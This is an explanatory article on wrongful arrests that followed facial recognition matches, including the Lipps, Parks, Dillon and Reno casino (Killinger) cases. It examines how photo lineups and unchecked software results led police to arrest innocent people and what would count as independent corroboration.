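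Zibolski apologized for the damage to public trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. "We still don't know who's involved and who's not involved," he said. The authorities had dismissed her charges without prejudice, which means prosecutors can file them again.

Lipps sued the city and Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the warrant, in federal court on September 15, 2026, seeking $10 million and a jury trial. Her lawyers allege false arrest and malicious prosecution, and say the department failed to train and supervise officers who used facial recognition results. They do not accuse Heck of running the search. Fargo's lawyers deny all of her allegations and have asked the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would prevent her from refiling it. The request was pending on December 2, 2026, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss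 Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

The denial seems at odds with what the former chief said in March, but admitting mistakes in an investigation is different from admitting that it violated someone's constitutional rights. Fargo can concede that its detectives misread the lead and still argue that they had probable cause.

### Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had made a similar mistake six years earlier. In January 2019, officers confronted a man accused of shoplifting at a hotel. He gave them a fake Tennessee driver's license, then fled in a rental car, nearly hitting an officer. Police sent out the license photo for a face search, which returned the name Nijeer Parks.

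The New York Times, which brought the case to public attention in December 2020, reported that an employee of the car rental company confirmed that the license photo showed the man police were after. Woodbridge police therefore had evidence, which Fargo police lacked, that the face on the card was the culprit's, but they had much less evidence that it was Parks's. A detective compared the license photo with Parks's state ID and agreed that they showed the same person.

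Parks had been about 30 miles away at the time and had a money transfer receipt to prove it. He spent ten days in jail. Because he had earlier convictions, he risked a long sentence if convicted, and he considered a plea deal. The court dismissed the case in November 2019 for lack of evidence, and Parks sued. If a detective had asked him where he was that afternoon and checked his answer, the case could have ended before the arrest.

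Randal Reid was driving to see his mother in Georgia the day after Thanksgiving in 2022 when police pulled him over on a Louisiana warrant. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, outside New Orleans, accused him of using stolen credit cards to buy designer handbags. Reid, who said he had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail.

A detective had obtained Reid's name through a Clearview search, but the sworn statement for the warrant attributed it to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. That wording would suggest to a judge that the name came from a person who knew something about the crime, and it removed the judge's best reason to ask what other evidence the detective had. Reid's lawyer and family gave the authorities photographs and video showing a mole on his face that the man in the store footage did not have. The sheriff's office then withdrew the warrant.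 The detective could have made the same comparison before requesting the warrant. Reid sued in 2023.

Both men, like Lipps, lived far from the crime, and that alone should have made police question the match. Clearview searches pictures from all over the country, so a lookalike it finds will usually live somewhere else. A real thief may also have traveled, so distance can't clear a suspect. But it makes travel the obvious thing to check, and a trip of hundreds of miles tends to leave traces in phone and bank records.

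Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma woman accused of bank fraud in Maryland, spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. "It's very obvious it's you," an officer told her, according to The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026). Williams had earlier convictions in Oklahoma for check offenses, which may have made the resemblance seem more persuasive but were not evidence that she had been in Maryland.

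The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest, and the city has had another such case. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old father, whom it calls Nick, who lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter by court order. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), published in a biometrics trade publication, blames police who treat candidate results as probable cause.

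### What the Washington Post found in police records

These cases came to light because the people arrested were innocent and could show it. To find out what police do more generally, Washington Post reporters asked for records. Their investigation, published in January 2025 and recounted in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 were not detailed enough to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

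The 65 percent figure (15 of 23) is a share of departments, so a department with a single such arrest counts the same as one that makes them every month. The 23 departments with usable records may also differ from the other 52. The true share could be higher if some of the 52 kept poor records because they were careless, or lower if the reporters heard back mainly from departments that used the software a lot. The finding does establish that the practice occurred in most of the departments whose files the reporters could read.

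Most of the arrests contradicted the departments' own policies, according to the Post's summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. Police often "confirmed" a match only by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a photo lineup to a witness, whom a lookalike can also mislead. Some officers wrote that a result was a "100% match" or that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified the culprit, according to *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025).

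The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests then known. Lazzaro gives counts for four kinds of failure, and the Washington Examiner's *Police relied on AI recognition software in 8 criminal arrests* adds a fifth, reliance on problematic witness statements.

| What police did | Cases, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Did not check the suspect's alibi | 6 |
| Relied on problematic witness statements | 6 |
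| Did not collect key pieces of evidence | 5 |
| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
| Ignored evidence that contradicted the match | 2 |

In one case police disregarded DNA and fingerprints that pointed to somebody else, and in another the suspect was pregnant. The reporters chose these eight cases because they had gone wrong, so the counts cannot show how often police skip such checks in general. Most of the steps skipped in these cases were routine, such as checking an alibi, which takes no knowledge of how face recognition works.

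### "Just a tool"

Police leaders generally say they never rely on a match alone. Nielsen, the West Fargo chief, called facial recognition "just a tool" and said his department does not base charges solely on it. Once the department passes a result to another agency, he said, that agency has to decide whether the evidence supports charges. His detectives' decision not to charge anyone is consistent with this.

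The claim is probably literally true of many of the bad arrests as well. In Fargo, there was a match, but a detective also compared photographs, a prosecutor reviewed the case and a judge signed off. In Woodbridge, there was a match and a comparison with a state ID. But these checks all depended on the software's choice of person, so they were unlikely to reveal that the choice was wrong. Fargo's new policy is more precise than the usual formula. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor has to make sure that "additional independent investigative steps and evidence" support the match. The policy's examples of ways to confirm an identity include interviews, phone data and bank records.

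The St. Louis police department's policy warned that facial recognition software was "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. Police still arrested Chris Gatlin after a face search, and he spent 16 months in jail.

Defenders of the police can fairly say that the evidence is lopsided. Cases in which the rule works are hard to see, because when a detective checks a lead and drops it, there is no arrest or lawsuit and usually no news story. Police departments could supply evidence of these cases, but few keep records of how they use the software, according to Lazzaro, and most don't have to report it. The Post also found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the search, which leaves defense lawyers with no reason to ask what else the police had.

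## When the confirming witness is not independent

Once a face search has produced a name, detectives often look for a witness to confirm it. In Robert Dillon's case they found the manager of the McDonald's, who picked his photograph from six and wrote that she was "100% percent sure." The warrant application presented her choice as support for the software's result. But police had included Dillon's photograph only because the software had ranked it highly for its likeness to the man she was trying to remember.

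Independent corroboration is evidence that links a person to a crime and does not come from the software's result. A record showing that the thief used the suspect's bank card counts, because it would exist whatever the suspect looked like. A witness picking the suspect from a lineup can also count if police had a reason other than his face to suspect him, but after a face search they often have no other reason.

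By April 2026 Yu and Wessler knew of at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups built around a false match. In the complaint it filed for Dillon in July, the ACLU put the number at more than half of the fifteen known cases, or at least eight. The increase probably reflects the case of Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, which became public in June. The Jacksonville sheriff's office had him extradited over a car theft and held him for nearly three months. His wife said officers told the family that the software had reported an 85 percent match, according to Gizmodo's *AI Facial Recognition Software Leads to False Arrests, Ruined Lives in Florida*.

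### How a lineup protects an innocent suspect

An American photo lineup usually shows the suspect and five fillers, people police know to be innocent. If police have the wrong suspect, the culprit is not in the lineup and the witness should pick no one. Some witnesses pick someone anyway, and the fillers are there to draw those mistaken picks away from the suspect. When a witness picks a filler, police know it is an error and nobody goes to jail. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* calls this error relatively harmless. Picking an innocent suspect is dangerous because it strengthens a suspicion police already hold.

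If all six faces in a lineup resemble the culprit equally, a mistaken pick lands on the suspect one time in six. Researchers therefore estimate the risk to an innocent suspect by dividing the rate of mistaken picks by the number of people in the lineup. The *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, a set of crime videos and mugshots for lineup experiments, yielded an estimate of 4.9 percent for lineups of six. This means about 29 percent of witnesses picked someone when the culprit was absent, and the method assumes that five out of six of those picks fell on fillers, the people in the lineup who are not suspects.

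The division by six works only if nothing about the suspect's photograph draws more picks than the others. Suppose that it draws k times as many as the average filler's, and that a share c of witnesses pick somebody. Then:

P(innocent suspect is picked) = c × k / (k + 5)

With k = 1 and c = 29 percent, this gives the 4.9 percent above. If the suspect's photograph draws five times as many picks as a filler's, half of the mistaken picks fall on him and his risk rises to about 15 percent. At twenty times, it is 23 percent. The true risk would be higher still, because c would probably rise too. Some witnesses who would have rejected six ordinary strangers will pick a photograph that closely resembles the person they saw.

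When police suspect a man because he owned the getaway car, any resemblance to the culprit beyond a general description is coincidence. Face search software selects for resemblance by comparing the culprit's image with millions of photos and returning the closest matches, so an innocent man at the top of the list has a high k before anyone chooses the fillers.

Police often make this worse by choosing fillers who resemble the suspect, since they know the culprit's appearance only from a still or a description. If a burglar has a heavy brow, a narrow chin and thinning hair, the software may find an innocent man who has all three. An officer then collects five photographs of men who look roughly like him, and perhaps two have the chin and one has the brow. Because the fillers were chosen for their likeness to the innocent man, not to the burglar, a witness who remembers the burglar will see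 the best likeness in the innocent man's picture.

Long before police had good face search software, Clark and Tunnicliff (2001), in *Selecting Lineup Foils in Eyewitness Identification Experiments*, had 187 participants view a staged crime and then try to identify the perpetrator from a lineup. Participants wrongly identified the innocent suspect more often when the fillers resembled him than when the fillers resembled the perpetrator.

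Adding more fillers may not help. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* reports simulations in which an innocent suspect looked more like the perpetrator than the fillers did. When the fillers were poor or only fair likenesses, it made no difference whether the lineup had three people or twelve. Better fillers help up to a point, but *Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) notes that if the fillers are too similar to the suspect, even a witness with a good memory of the perpetrator may struggle. Police can't simply fill the other five places with lookalikes from the software's candidate list, because they don't know that those people are innocent, and a mistaken pick of any of them could start another wrong investigation.

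A lineup in which the suspect stands out also weakens the evidence against guilty people. Colloff, Wade and Strange, in *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, ran an experiment with 8,925 people and found that such lineups made witnesses worse at telling innocent suspects from guilty ones. Their suspects stood out because of a distinctive feature, which is a more obvious problem than a strong general resemblance to the culprit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to lineups that follow a facial recognition match.

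### An experiment with lookalikes

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, built lineups the way a detective with a false match would. Using real booking photographs of Black men, they chose eight men to play culprits and searched for each culprit's face in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. They had removed the culprit's own pictures from the galleries, so the top result was always an innocent lookalike. They put that man's photograph in a lineup with five fillers.

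The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student studied a photograph of a culprit, sorted eight other pictures into those that showed him and those that didn't, and took a one-minute break. The experimenter then showed them six photographs one at a time, with instructions adapted from those used by police in Portland, Oregon. Each student did this for six culprits. The fillers for each culprit stayed the same, so only the lookalike changed.

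| Gallery searched | Picked the lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, about 32 percent of all picks were of the lookalike, roughly twice the one in six expected by chance. He received about 2.4 times as many picks as the average filler, compared with 1.3 times for the two smaller galleries. The software's average similarity score between the culprit and the lookalike also rose, from 0.18 with the smallest gallery to 0.41 with the largest.

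When the real culprit was in the lineup, the students picked him about 55 percent of the time. They were 6.7 times as likely to pick the culprit as to pick a lookalike from the 500-image gallery, but only 2.7 times as likely to pick him as to pick a lookalike from the 24,000-image gallery. If a match from a poor still had a 44 percent chance of being right, a witness's pick would raise that to 84 percent with the smaller gallery and 68 percent with the larger one. If the lookalike were as convincing as the culprit, a pick would not raise it at all.

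So a lineup after a face search provides some information, but less as the gallery grows. The largest gallery in the experiment was tiny compared with those police use. Michigan's search in the Robert Williams case covered about 49 million photographs, although only those of people of his sex and race would have supplied close matches.

The experiment used only eight faces. The results for the two smaller galleries pool two rounds of testing, while those for the largest come only from the second round, in which two of the six culprits were new. This difference may partly explain why students also picked more fillers in the largest gallery's lineups, though that increase could be chance. In other respects the students had an easier task than real witnesses. They had studied a clear picture minutes before, and the fillers were chosen to resemble the culprit, which should have protected the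 innocent man better than the usual police method does.

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries made witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but their evidence for this is weaker. On a scale of 1 to 10, students who picked somebody from a lineup based on the largest gallery gave an average confidence of 6.2, compared with 5.4 for the middle gallery and 5.8 for the smallest. The difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant, but the difference between the largest and smallest was not.

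In guidelines from 2020, which the Notre Dame researchers discuss, psychologists recommended that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone before putting them in a lineup. It is unsettled whether a face match alone provides such grounds, but under a new Indiana law it does not.

### Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over a theft from a shop and held him for about thirty hours. The state police had run a still from the shop's surveillance video through facial recognition software, which returned 243 candidates. An examiner chose Williams, who was ninth on the list, over the eight people the software had ranked as more similar. His old driver's license photo then went into a six-photo lineup.

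Police counted the woman who picked out Williams's photo as a second source, but she had not seen the theft. She had only watched the surveillance video that the probe image came from. An eyewitness has a memory of the culprit that the camera didn't supply, such as the voice, the walk or the face from another side. This woman had no such memory. If poor light in the video made the thief look like Williams, it would have misled the software, the examiner and her in the same way.

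The witness who identified Porcha Woodruff had seen the crime. In February 2023, six Detroit officers arrested Woodruff at her door, in front of her children, for a carjacking. A face search on a surveillance still had returned an old booking photograph of her, and the carjacking victim picked her from a lineup. According to Argueta and colleagues, police used an older driver's license picture in that lineup instead of the booking photograph or her current license picture, so the victim judged how she had looked years earlier.

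Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not said the culprit was pregnant. The six pictures shown to the victim were of faces, so the victim could not have noticed the difference. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later, and Woodruff's lawsuit against the police failed in 2025.

After a false facial recognition match, Detroit police also showed a witness a photo lineup that included Michael Oliver, who had tattoos covering both arms. They arrested him in July 2019 and held him for three days.

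In all three cases, police obtained the warrant based only on the false match and the lineup, according to the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024). In September 2019, between Oliver's arrest and Williams's, Detroit adopted a policy telling officers that a face search result was not a positive identification and that they had to investigate further. In the two later cases, officers could cite the lineup as that further investigation. After Woodruff's arrest became public, the city's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup can taint the lineup by presenting "a person who looks most like the suspect". Detroit has since agreed, in settling Williams's lawsuit, to stop seeking warrants based only on a face search result and a lineup.

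### St. Louis and New York

Christopher Gatlin's accuser was the victim of the crime but was in no position to identify anyone. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. The Washington Post reported that the guard told detectives he remembered almost nothing, because the beating had injured his brain. The attacker in the video wore a hood and a surgical mask. Months later, police ran a still from the video through face search software, which returned several names, and put Gatlin's picture in a lineup for the guard. The guard picked Gatlin, and police arrested him in August 2021.

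A witness with a weak memory is more likely to pick an innocent lookalike, because he may not remember the detail that would rule the man out. Someone who remembers only a general impression can do little more than pick the closest of six faces, and in this case the software had probably already supplied the closest face. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before his release, and the guard came to doubt the identification.

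New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman reported that a man had exposed himself to her. Police ran a facial recognition search on a blurry camera image and put Williams in a photo lineup, and the woman picked him. Williams is eight inches taller and about seventy pounds heavier than the man she had described. Location data from his phone put him miles away at the time, according to The New York Times, and prosecutors dropped the case that summer.

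A lineup of headshots hides most of what would have distinguished these people from the culprits, such as height, weight, pregnancy and tattooed arms. It shows only the face, which the software had already used to match them to the culprits. Any of the investigators could have compared the suspect's height or build with the video or the witness's description before arranging a lineup, and in Trevis Williams's case that comparison should have ruled him out.

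### Robert Dillon

The most detailed account of such a lineup comes from Dillon's lawsuit. It gives only one side, and no court has ruled on it. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed in June, named the sheriff of Pinellas County as a defendant because his office runs the face search system. The amended July version does not name him.

According to the July version, the restaurant manager was working on the night in November 2023 when a man tried to get a girl to leave with him. She told police that she was busy and had not seen or heard all of it. She also said she knew the man as a regular customer who often seemed to be on drugs. He stopped coming after the incident.

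The investigator, Scott O'Connell, called Dillon the same day O'Connell received the "93% match". Dillon says he told O'Connell that he lived in Fort Myers, that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach except to pass the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He recalls O'Connell answering that he was convinced it was Dillon. The complaint says O'Connell kept no record of the call.

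On January 10, 2024, more than two months after the incident, another officer took six photographs to the restaurant. He showed them to the manager one at a time, and then all together. A witness who can compare six pictures side by side may choose the one most like the culprit without considering whether it matches well enough. The warrant application called the lineup "sequential". Nobody showed any photographs to the girl, the only person known to have spoken with the man at length.

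The manager's claim to know the culprit could have been the best evidence in the file, because she had seen him several times, in good light and at close range. But she described him as a regular at the McDonald's, and Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away, was unlikely to be one. The complaint alleges that O'Connell left both the word "regular" and Dillon's residence in Fort Myers out of the application. He did include that she had picked Dillon, and added that this was "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge reading that sentence would see two sources in agreement, but the ACLU's lawyers say her choice "merely repeats" the first.

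Jacksonville Beach had a written rule against relying on the software alone. Officers had to treat search results strictly as leads and act on the agency's "own identity determination". According to the complaint, an officer could reasonably think that a lineup was such a determination. Many police rules have the same gap, because a lineup built from a face search satisfies a ban on relying "solely" on the software but adds little independent evidence.

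Jacksonville Beach police have said only that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to go forward. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said a face search hit does not amount to probable cause. Both agencies told ABC News they could not comment on the suit (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology*, 2026). The Pinellas sheriff's office called the claim that it had failed to train users "patently false" and said any officer who treated a photograph in the search results as probable cause was wrong to do so and was solely liable. No ruling on Dillon's claims had come to light by early December 2026.

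### Confirmation without a lineup

Some police forces skipped the lineup and showed one person one picture. In Alonzo Sawyer's case in Maryland, transit police arrested him in March 2022 for an assault he did not commit. According to the Dillon complaint, an officer confirmed the match by eye. The New Yorker identified that officer as Sawyer's probation officer, who had met Sawyer only briefly. The case is sometimes counted as a lineup case, including by Argueta and colleagues.

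No lineup seems to have taken place in Kimberlee Williams's case either. Detectives in Maryland compared her photograph with the bank's pictures and thought the two women looked alike. Her case also shows how one search can look like several confirmations. The bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County that facial recognition software had identified her. To police in two other counties, the investigator wrote that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was "a suspect in" the Montgomery County case. Detectives in those two counties could easily have believed that another police force had found its own evidence against her, but all three counties were relying on the same search. Yu and Wessler say the police also ignored a separate lead, a name on a fraudulent check that had nothing to do with the bank's account holders.

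In a lineup, a witness who is guessing will usually pick a filler, which reveals the guess. Showing the witness a single photograph removes that modest protection, because anyone who guesses yes identifies the suspect. In the Nijeer Parks case in New Jersey, the lead detective showed Parks's photograph to an eyewitness, who identified him, according to Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification*.

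### What would count as independent

Evidence is independent of a face search if it could have pointed to somebody else. The best source is the crime itself, because what the culprit left behind did not depend on the candidate list. Detectives in Jacksonville Beach had several such leads. The man in the video collected an order he had not placed at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers believe he ordered through the restaurant's app or website. That order should have been tied to a payment card, a phone number or an email address. The lawyers say police never asked for those details or searched older footage for the regular customer's earlier visits, which might have produced a better picture.

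Transaction records of this kind can directly identify a culprit. They can also clear a suspect, as bank records did for Angela Lipps. But a thief may pay with a stolen card, in which case the name on the account belongs to another victim.

Phone location is most useful when the suspect lives far from the crime. A phone can stay at home while its owner travels, so its absence from the scene is weaker evidence than its presence there. Its absence is much harder to explain away when messages or work records also place the owner elsewhere. According to Biometric Update, Dillon no longer faced charges after he sent prosecutors text messages showing that he had spent the day of the incident at work. One of the two men misidentified in Jacksonville has produced timesheets. Police could have asked for the messages or timesheets before making an arrest.

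An unrelated person who looks like the culprit is no more likely than anyone else to share the culprit's fingerprints or DNA. In the Parks case, police had collected fingerprints and DNA but sought his arrest without waiting for the results, which would have pointed to another man. For an independent check, investigators have to compare this evidence with that of the person the face search named. If they instead search a print from the scene against a database of millions, they are again looking for the closest of many, and a poor print can resemble other people's.

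A witness who knows the person can also supply independent evidence, since people recognize a familiar face far more reliably than a stranger's. Whether the evidence is independent depends on how police obtain it. If a shop assistant says before anyone has run a search that the man in the video is her former neighbor, and the software then returns that neighbor, the two identifications are independent. If police show her the software's candidate and ask whether it is him, they have told her the answer they expect. The witness also needs to know the person well. Sawyer's wife, who said that the man in the video was not her husband, could have told police more about his face, height and age than a probation officer who had met him briefly.

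## The Reno casino arrest and other matches made by private companies

Early on September 17, 2023, security guards at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, handcuffed Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver. The casino's facial recognition software had matched him to a man the casino had banned that March. A Reno police officer arrested Killinger for trespassing and took him to jail, where fingerprints showed that he was who he had said he was. Police had not run a face search. The guards told the officer about the match, much as a bank's investigator told police in Maryland that Kimberlee Williams was their suspect.

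### From an alert to an arrest

When staff at a casino or shop catch someone stealing, cheating or, as in the Reno case, sleeping on the premises, they ban the person and add a photograph to the watchlist. If the software later flags a visitor as that person, a guard who agrees can ask the visitor to leave, which spoils an innocent person's evening, or the business can call the police.

Fargo police had to show both that Angela Lipps was the woman in the picture and that this woman was the thief. A charge of trespassing after a casino ban depends only on identity, because anyone who has not been banned may walk in. There is no stolen property to look for and no victim to question, so an officer who accepts the match has accepted almost the whole case.

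The officer also knows very little about the match. When police run their own search, an operator sees the probe image, the candidate list and the scores, and the department can require a record of them. At a casino, the officer hears about the match from a guard, as with any shopkeeper's complaint, and the department's rules for its own searches may not apply. The Fargo case went through a prosecutor and a judge before Lipps was arrested, whereas an officer at a casino can make an arrest before any lawyer or judge sees the case.

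How far to trust an alert depends on numbers the officer doesn't have. Suppose again that a casino has 10,000 visitors a day, that one of them is banned, and that the system catches nine in ten banned visitors. If it wrongly flags one visitor in a thousand, an alert is right about 8 percent of the time. If it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, an alert is right about 90 percent of the time. Guards see the false alarms, so they may have some sense of how often their system is wrong. An officer who comes only when the guards are convinced never sees the alarms they dismissed, and may conclude that the software is rarely wrong.

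The officer has one advantage over a detective with a candidate list, because the suspect is present and can answer questions and empty his pockets.

### The night at the Peppermill

Most of the detail comes from Killinger's side. *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), the lawsuit filed for him against the arresting officer, Richard Jager, quotes Jager's body camera recording with time stamps. The court can therefore check the quotations, although Keyser-Cooper chose which ones to include.

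Killinger arrived at about 11:30 p.m. and went to a craps table, where he handed the dealer his casino loyalty card, which was in his own name. He estimates he had gambled at the casino hundreds of times. At about 3 a.m., $200 ahead, he cashed in his chips and started to leave. A guard greeted him with "Hi Mike, how are you?" and asked for identification. Killinger showed his driver's license, and the guard apologized, called him Mr. Killinger and backed off.

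Moments later several guards surrounded him, handcuffed him and told him he was under arrest for trespassing. One guard had already checked the alert against an identity document and let him go, but someone at the casino disregarded that result. Keyser-Cooper does not say who did so or why.

She refers to the banned man only as M.E. The casino had barred M.E. on March 26, and Killinger says he himself had played there many times in the months since without trouble. If the cameras were checking faces against the watchlist on those nights, either Killinger's face had scored below the cutoff or staff had dismissed the alerts. Either would have been a reason to doubt the new match. While they waited for the police, the guards could have looked up the casino's records of Killinger's play, which would have shown a regular customer with an established account.

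News reports differ on the score. *Trucker wrongly detained through casino’s AI identification software now suing officer*, on the trucking news site CDLLife, gives 99.9 percent. The complaint gives 100 percent, as does Jager each time he mentions the score in the recording, repeating what the guards had told him. The difference hardly matters because neither figure is a probability.

The two driver's licenses, by Keyser-Cooper's account, differed in nearly everything except the faces.

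| | Jason Killinger | M.E., the banned man |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 6 ft 1 in | four inches shorter |
| Weight | 285 pounds | 50 pounds lighter |
| Eyes | blue | hazel |
| License | commercial, Class A | ordinary, Class C |
| Endorsements | tankers, passengers, school buses, double and triple trailers | none |

The men also had different addresses and signatures, and M.E. was older, by five years in one part of the complaint and nearly seven in another. The weight on a license is often out of date, but that would not explain a four-inch difference in height. Killinger also had his player's card and a debit card in his pocket, and his vehicle registration, insurance card, UPS pay stub, union card and a medical card for commercial drivers in his car outside. All of them had his name on them.

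### The officer's reasoning

When Jager walked into the security office, Killinger said, "Thank God you're here!" Jager looked at the two licenses, remarked on the casino's "fancy software" and went outside to ask for a records check on both men. The check showed that both licenses were valid and neither man had ever been arrested.

Two valid licenses in different names most likely belong to two people, and Jager considered this. He told his supervisor by phone that Killinger might be who he claimed to be and might never have been banned, "which I doubt because their software is pretty cool". He thought it more likely that Killinger had "a hookup with the DMV" (Department of Motor Vehicles) and had registered there under two names. The supervisor had already suggested arresting Killinger and checking his fingerprints.

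Differences between the licenses could not disprove that theory, because a man with a false identity would naturally have two licenses that differed. Killinger asked Jager to compare the endorsements, and Jager agreed that only one license had them. If an officer had found M.E. at the Reno address on his license while Killinger was with Jager, that would have settled the matter. Killinger offered his pay stub, but Jager answered that only fingerprints would do.

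The city argues, according to the local news outlet This Is Reno, that Real IDs can still be fraudulent. A Real ID is a license that meets federal identity standards, and Nevada issues one only to an applicant who appears in person with documents such as a birth certificate or passport. The strength of the city's defense depends on how likely fraud was in this case. Suppose, generously, that the alert alone had a 90 percent chance of being right, and that one banned person in a hundred could produce a valid state license with his own photograph and somebody else's name. Almost every innocent visitor with a license can produce a valid one in his own name. The odds that Killinger was M.E. then fall from 9 to 1 in favor to 9 to 100, or about 8 percent. If only one banned person in a thousand could do it, the chance is below 1 percent. These inputs are invented, but the license check would still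 have been strong evidence that Killinger was not M.E. if they were off by a good deal.

Jager told a colleague that "this poor guy might legitimately be somebody else", and he told a jail employee that he more or less believed Killinger. He decided against adding a second charge in case Killinger had given his real name. But he also said that the police had used such systems to catch homicide suspects and that the systems were fairly reliable. The psychology of overreliance may help explain why he trusted software he did not know over the identity card in his hand. On the recording, he explained that the software, the pictures and his own eyes all agreed, but all three reflected the same resemblance.

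Jager explained that trespassing usually led to a citation, a written order to appear in court, but that he couldn't issue one to a man he couldn't identify. If Killinger had falsely said he was M.E. instead of denying it, he could have received a citation and gone home.

### The report, the fingerprints and the charge

Jager booked him as "John Doe". In the arrest report he wrote that the suspect had presented "conflicting identification" and had identified himself as M.E. when the casino banned him in March. Jager described the details on the two licenses as fairly similar, with eye color the only major difference.

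Keyser-Cooper calls this fabricated evidence, since Killinger had shown identification in only one name and had never claimed another. Jager's side could answer that he sincerely thought one man was using both licenses and reported what he believed. That answer is weaker as a defense of what he left out. By her account, the report did not mention the differences in height and weight, the pay stub Killinger had offered or Jager's own doubts, so a prosecutor who read it could not have known that Jager half believed Killinger.

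Jail staff sent Killinger's prints to the Western Identification Network, a fingerprint database that several states share, which identified him as Jason Killinger. Jager was somewhat lucky that this worked, because he knew that neither man had an arrest record and so could not be sure that the database held either man's prints. The complaint does not explain how Killinger's came to be there.

Killinger left the jail at about 4:10 that afternoon. Keyser-Cooper counts 11 hours in police custody, about an hour and twenty minutes with Jager and the rest at the jail. Wilkins gives 12 in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest*. Neither figure includes the time the guards held him before Jager arrived, which Keyser-Cooper puts at up to two hours. She also estimates that he spent just under four hours in handcuffs and complained to Jager about the pain some twenty times. The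 next day, a doctor found that he had strained shoulders and bruised wrists.

Despite the fingerprints, the city replaced "John Doe" with Killinger's name and kept prosecuting him, although the casino had never banned anyone called Killinger. He paid a lawyer about $1,800. On November 9, 2023, a municipal judge dismissed the charge without prejudice because the prosecutor wanted the option of charging him again within a year while the police fraud unit investigated. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1311* (2025), a Reno detective later testified that she had concluded Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger and that she was ordered not to write a report about it.

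### The lawsuits

Killinger sued the casino first and settled for an undisclosed amount. On July 30, 2025, he sued Jager in federal court, alleging that the officer had fabricated evidence, deceived the court, prosecuted him maliciously and used excessive force by leaving the handcuffs on.

In a deposition in early 2026, Jager said that by custom and policy the Reno police accepted facial recognition matches from reputable businesses to identify people, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He also said that he had since been trained in facial recognition and would not make the same decision again. His account of department custom helps Killinger against the city, but it also helps Jager, because an officer who followed department practice carries less of the blame. His admission about training is more convincing because it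 does not help him.

In late March 2026 the judge, Miranda Du, allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. She also found that Jager had qualified immunity, a legal protection for individual officers, for the arrest itself, as Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reported. The other claims against him continued. (IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* dates the ruling to April 2025, three months before the suit against Jager began.)

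The new complaint, from April 2026, alleges a widespread practice in which hundreds of city employees made "thousands of arrests in the same manner over a period of years". It also alleges that the city failed to train officers in facial recognition. Jager's deposition supports the claim that such a practice existed, but the number is still an allegation. The legal objection is that officers arrested people without checking. A casino's software may well have been correct about most of the people it flagged, so even if the number is right, it would not mean that police arrested thousands of innocent people.

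The city was refusing to answer questions from the press about the case, Our Town Reno reported, and the police department declined to comment to the Reno Gazette-Journal. This Is Reno (2026) reported in February that the City Attorney's Office had accused one of the outlet's journalists in court of conspiring with Keyser-Cooper. The outlet, which is a party to this dispute, calls the accusation false.

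Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*, reported on September 24 that Killinger had the support of the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. By mid-October the question of the city's liability had narrowed to how it trained its officers, according to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. No ruling on that question was known as of early December 2026.

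Police could run their own comparison before acting on a company's match. In neighboring Sparks, police who want to use facial recognition against shoplifting said they would review potential suspects in the county sheriff's database and then conduct a separate analysis, according to The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting*. That would have done little for Killinger, because the sheriff's database holds photographs of people the jail has booked, and neither he nor M.E. had ever been arrested. A second face search would also have tested only the resemblance, which nobody disputed.

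### Harvey Murphy and the Houston robbery

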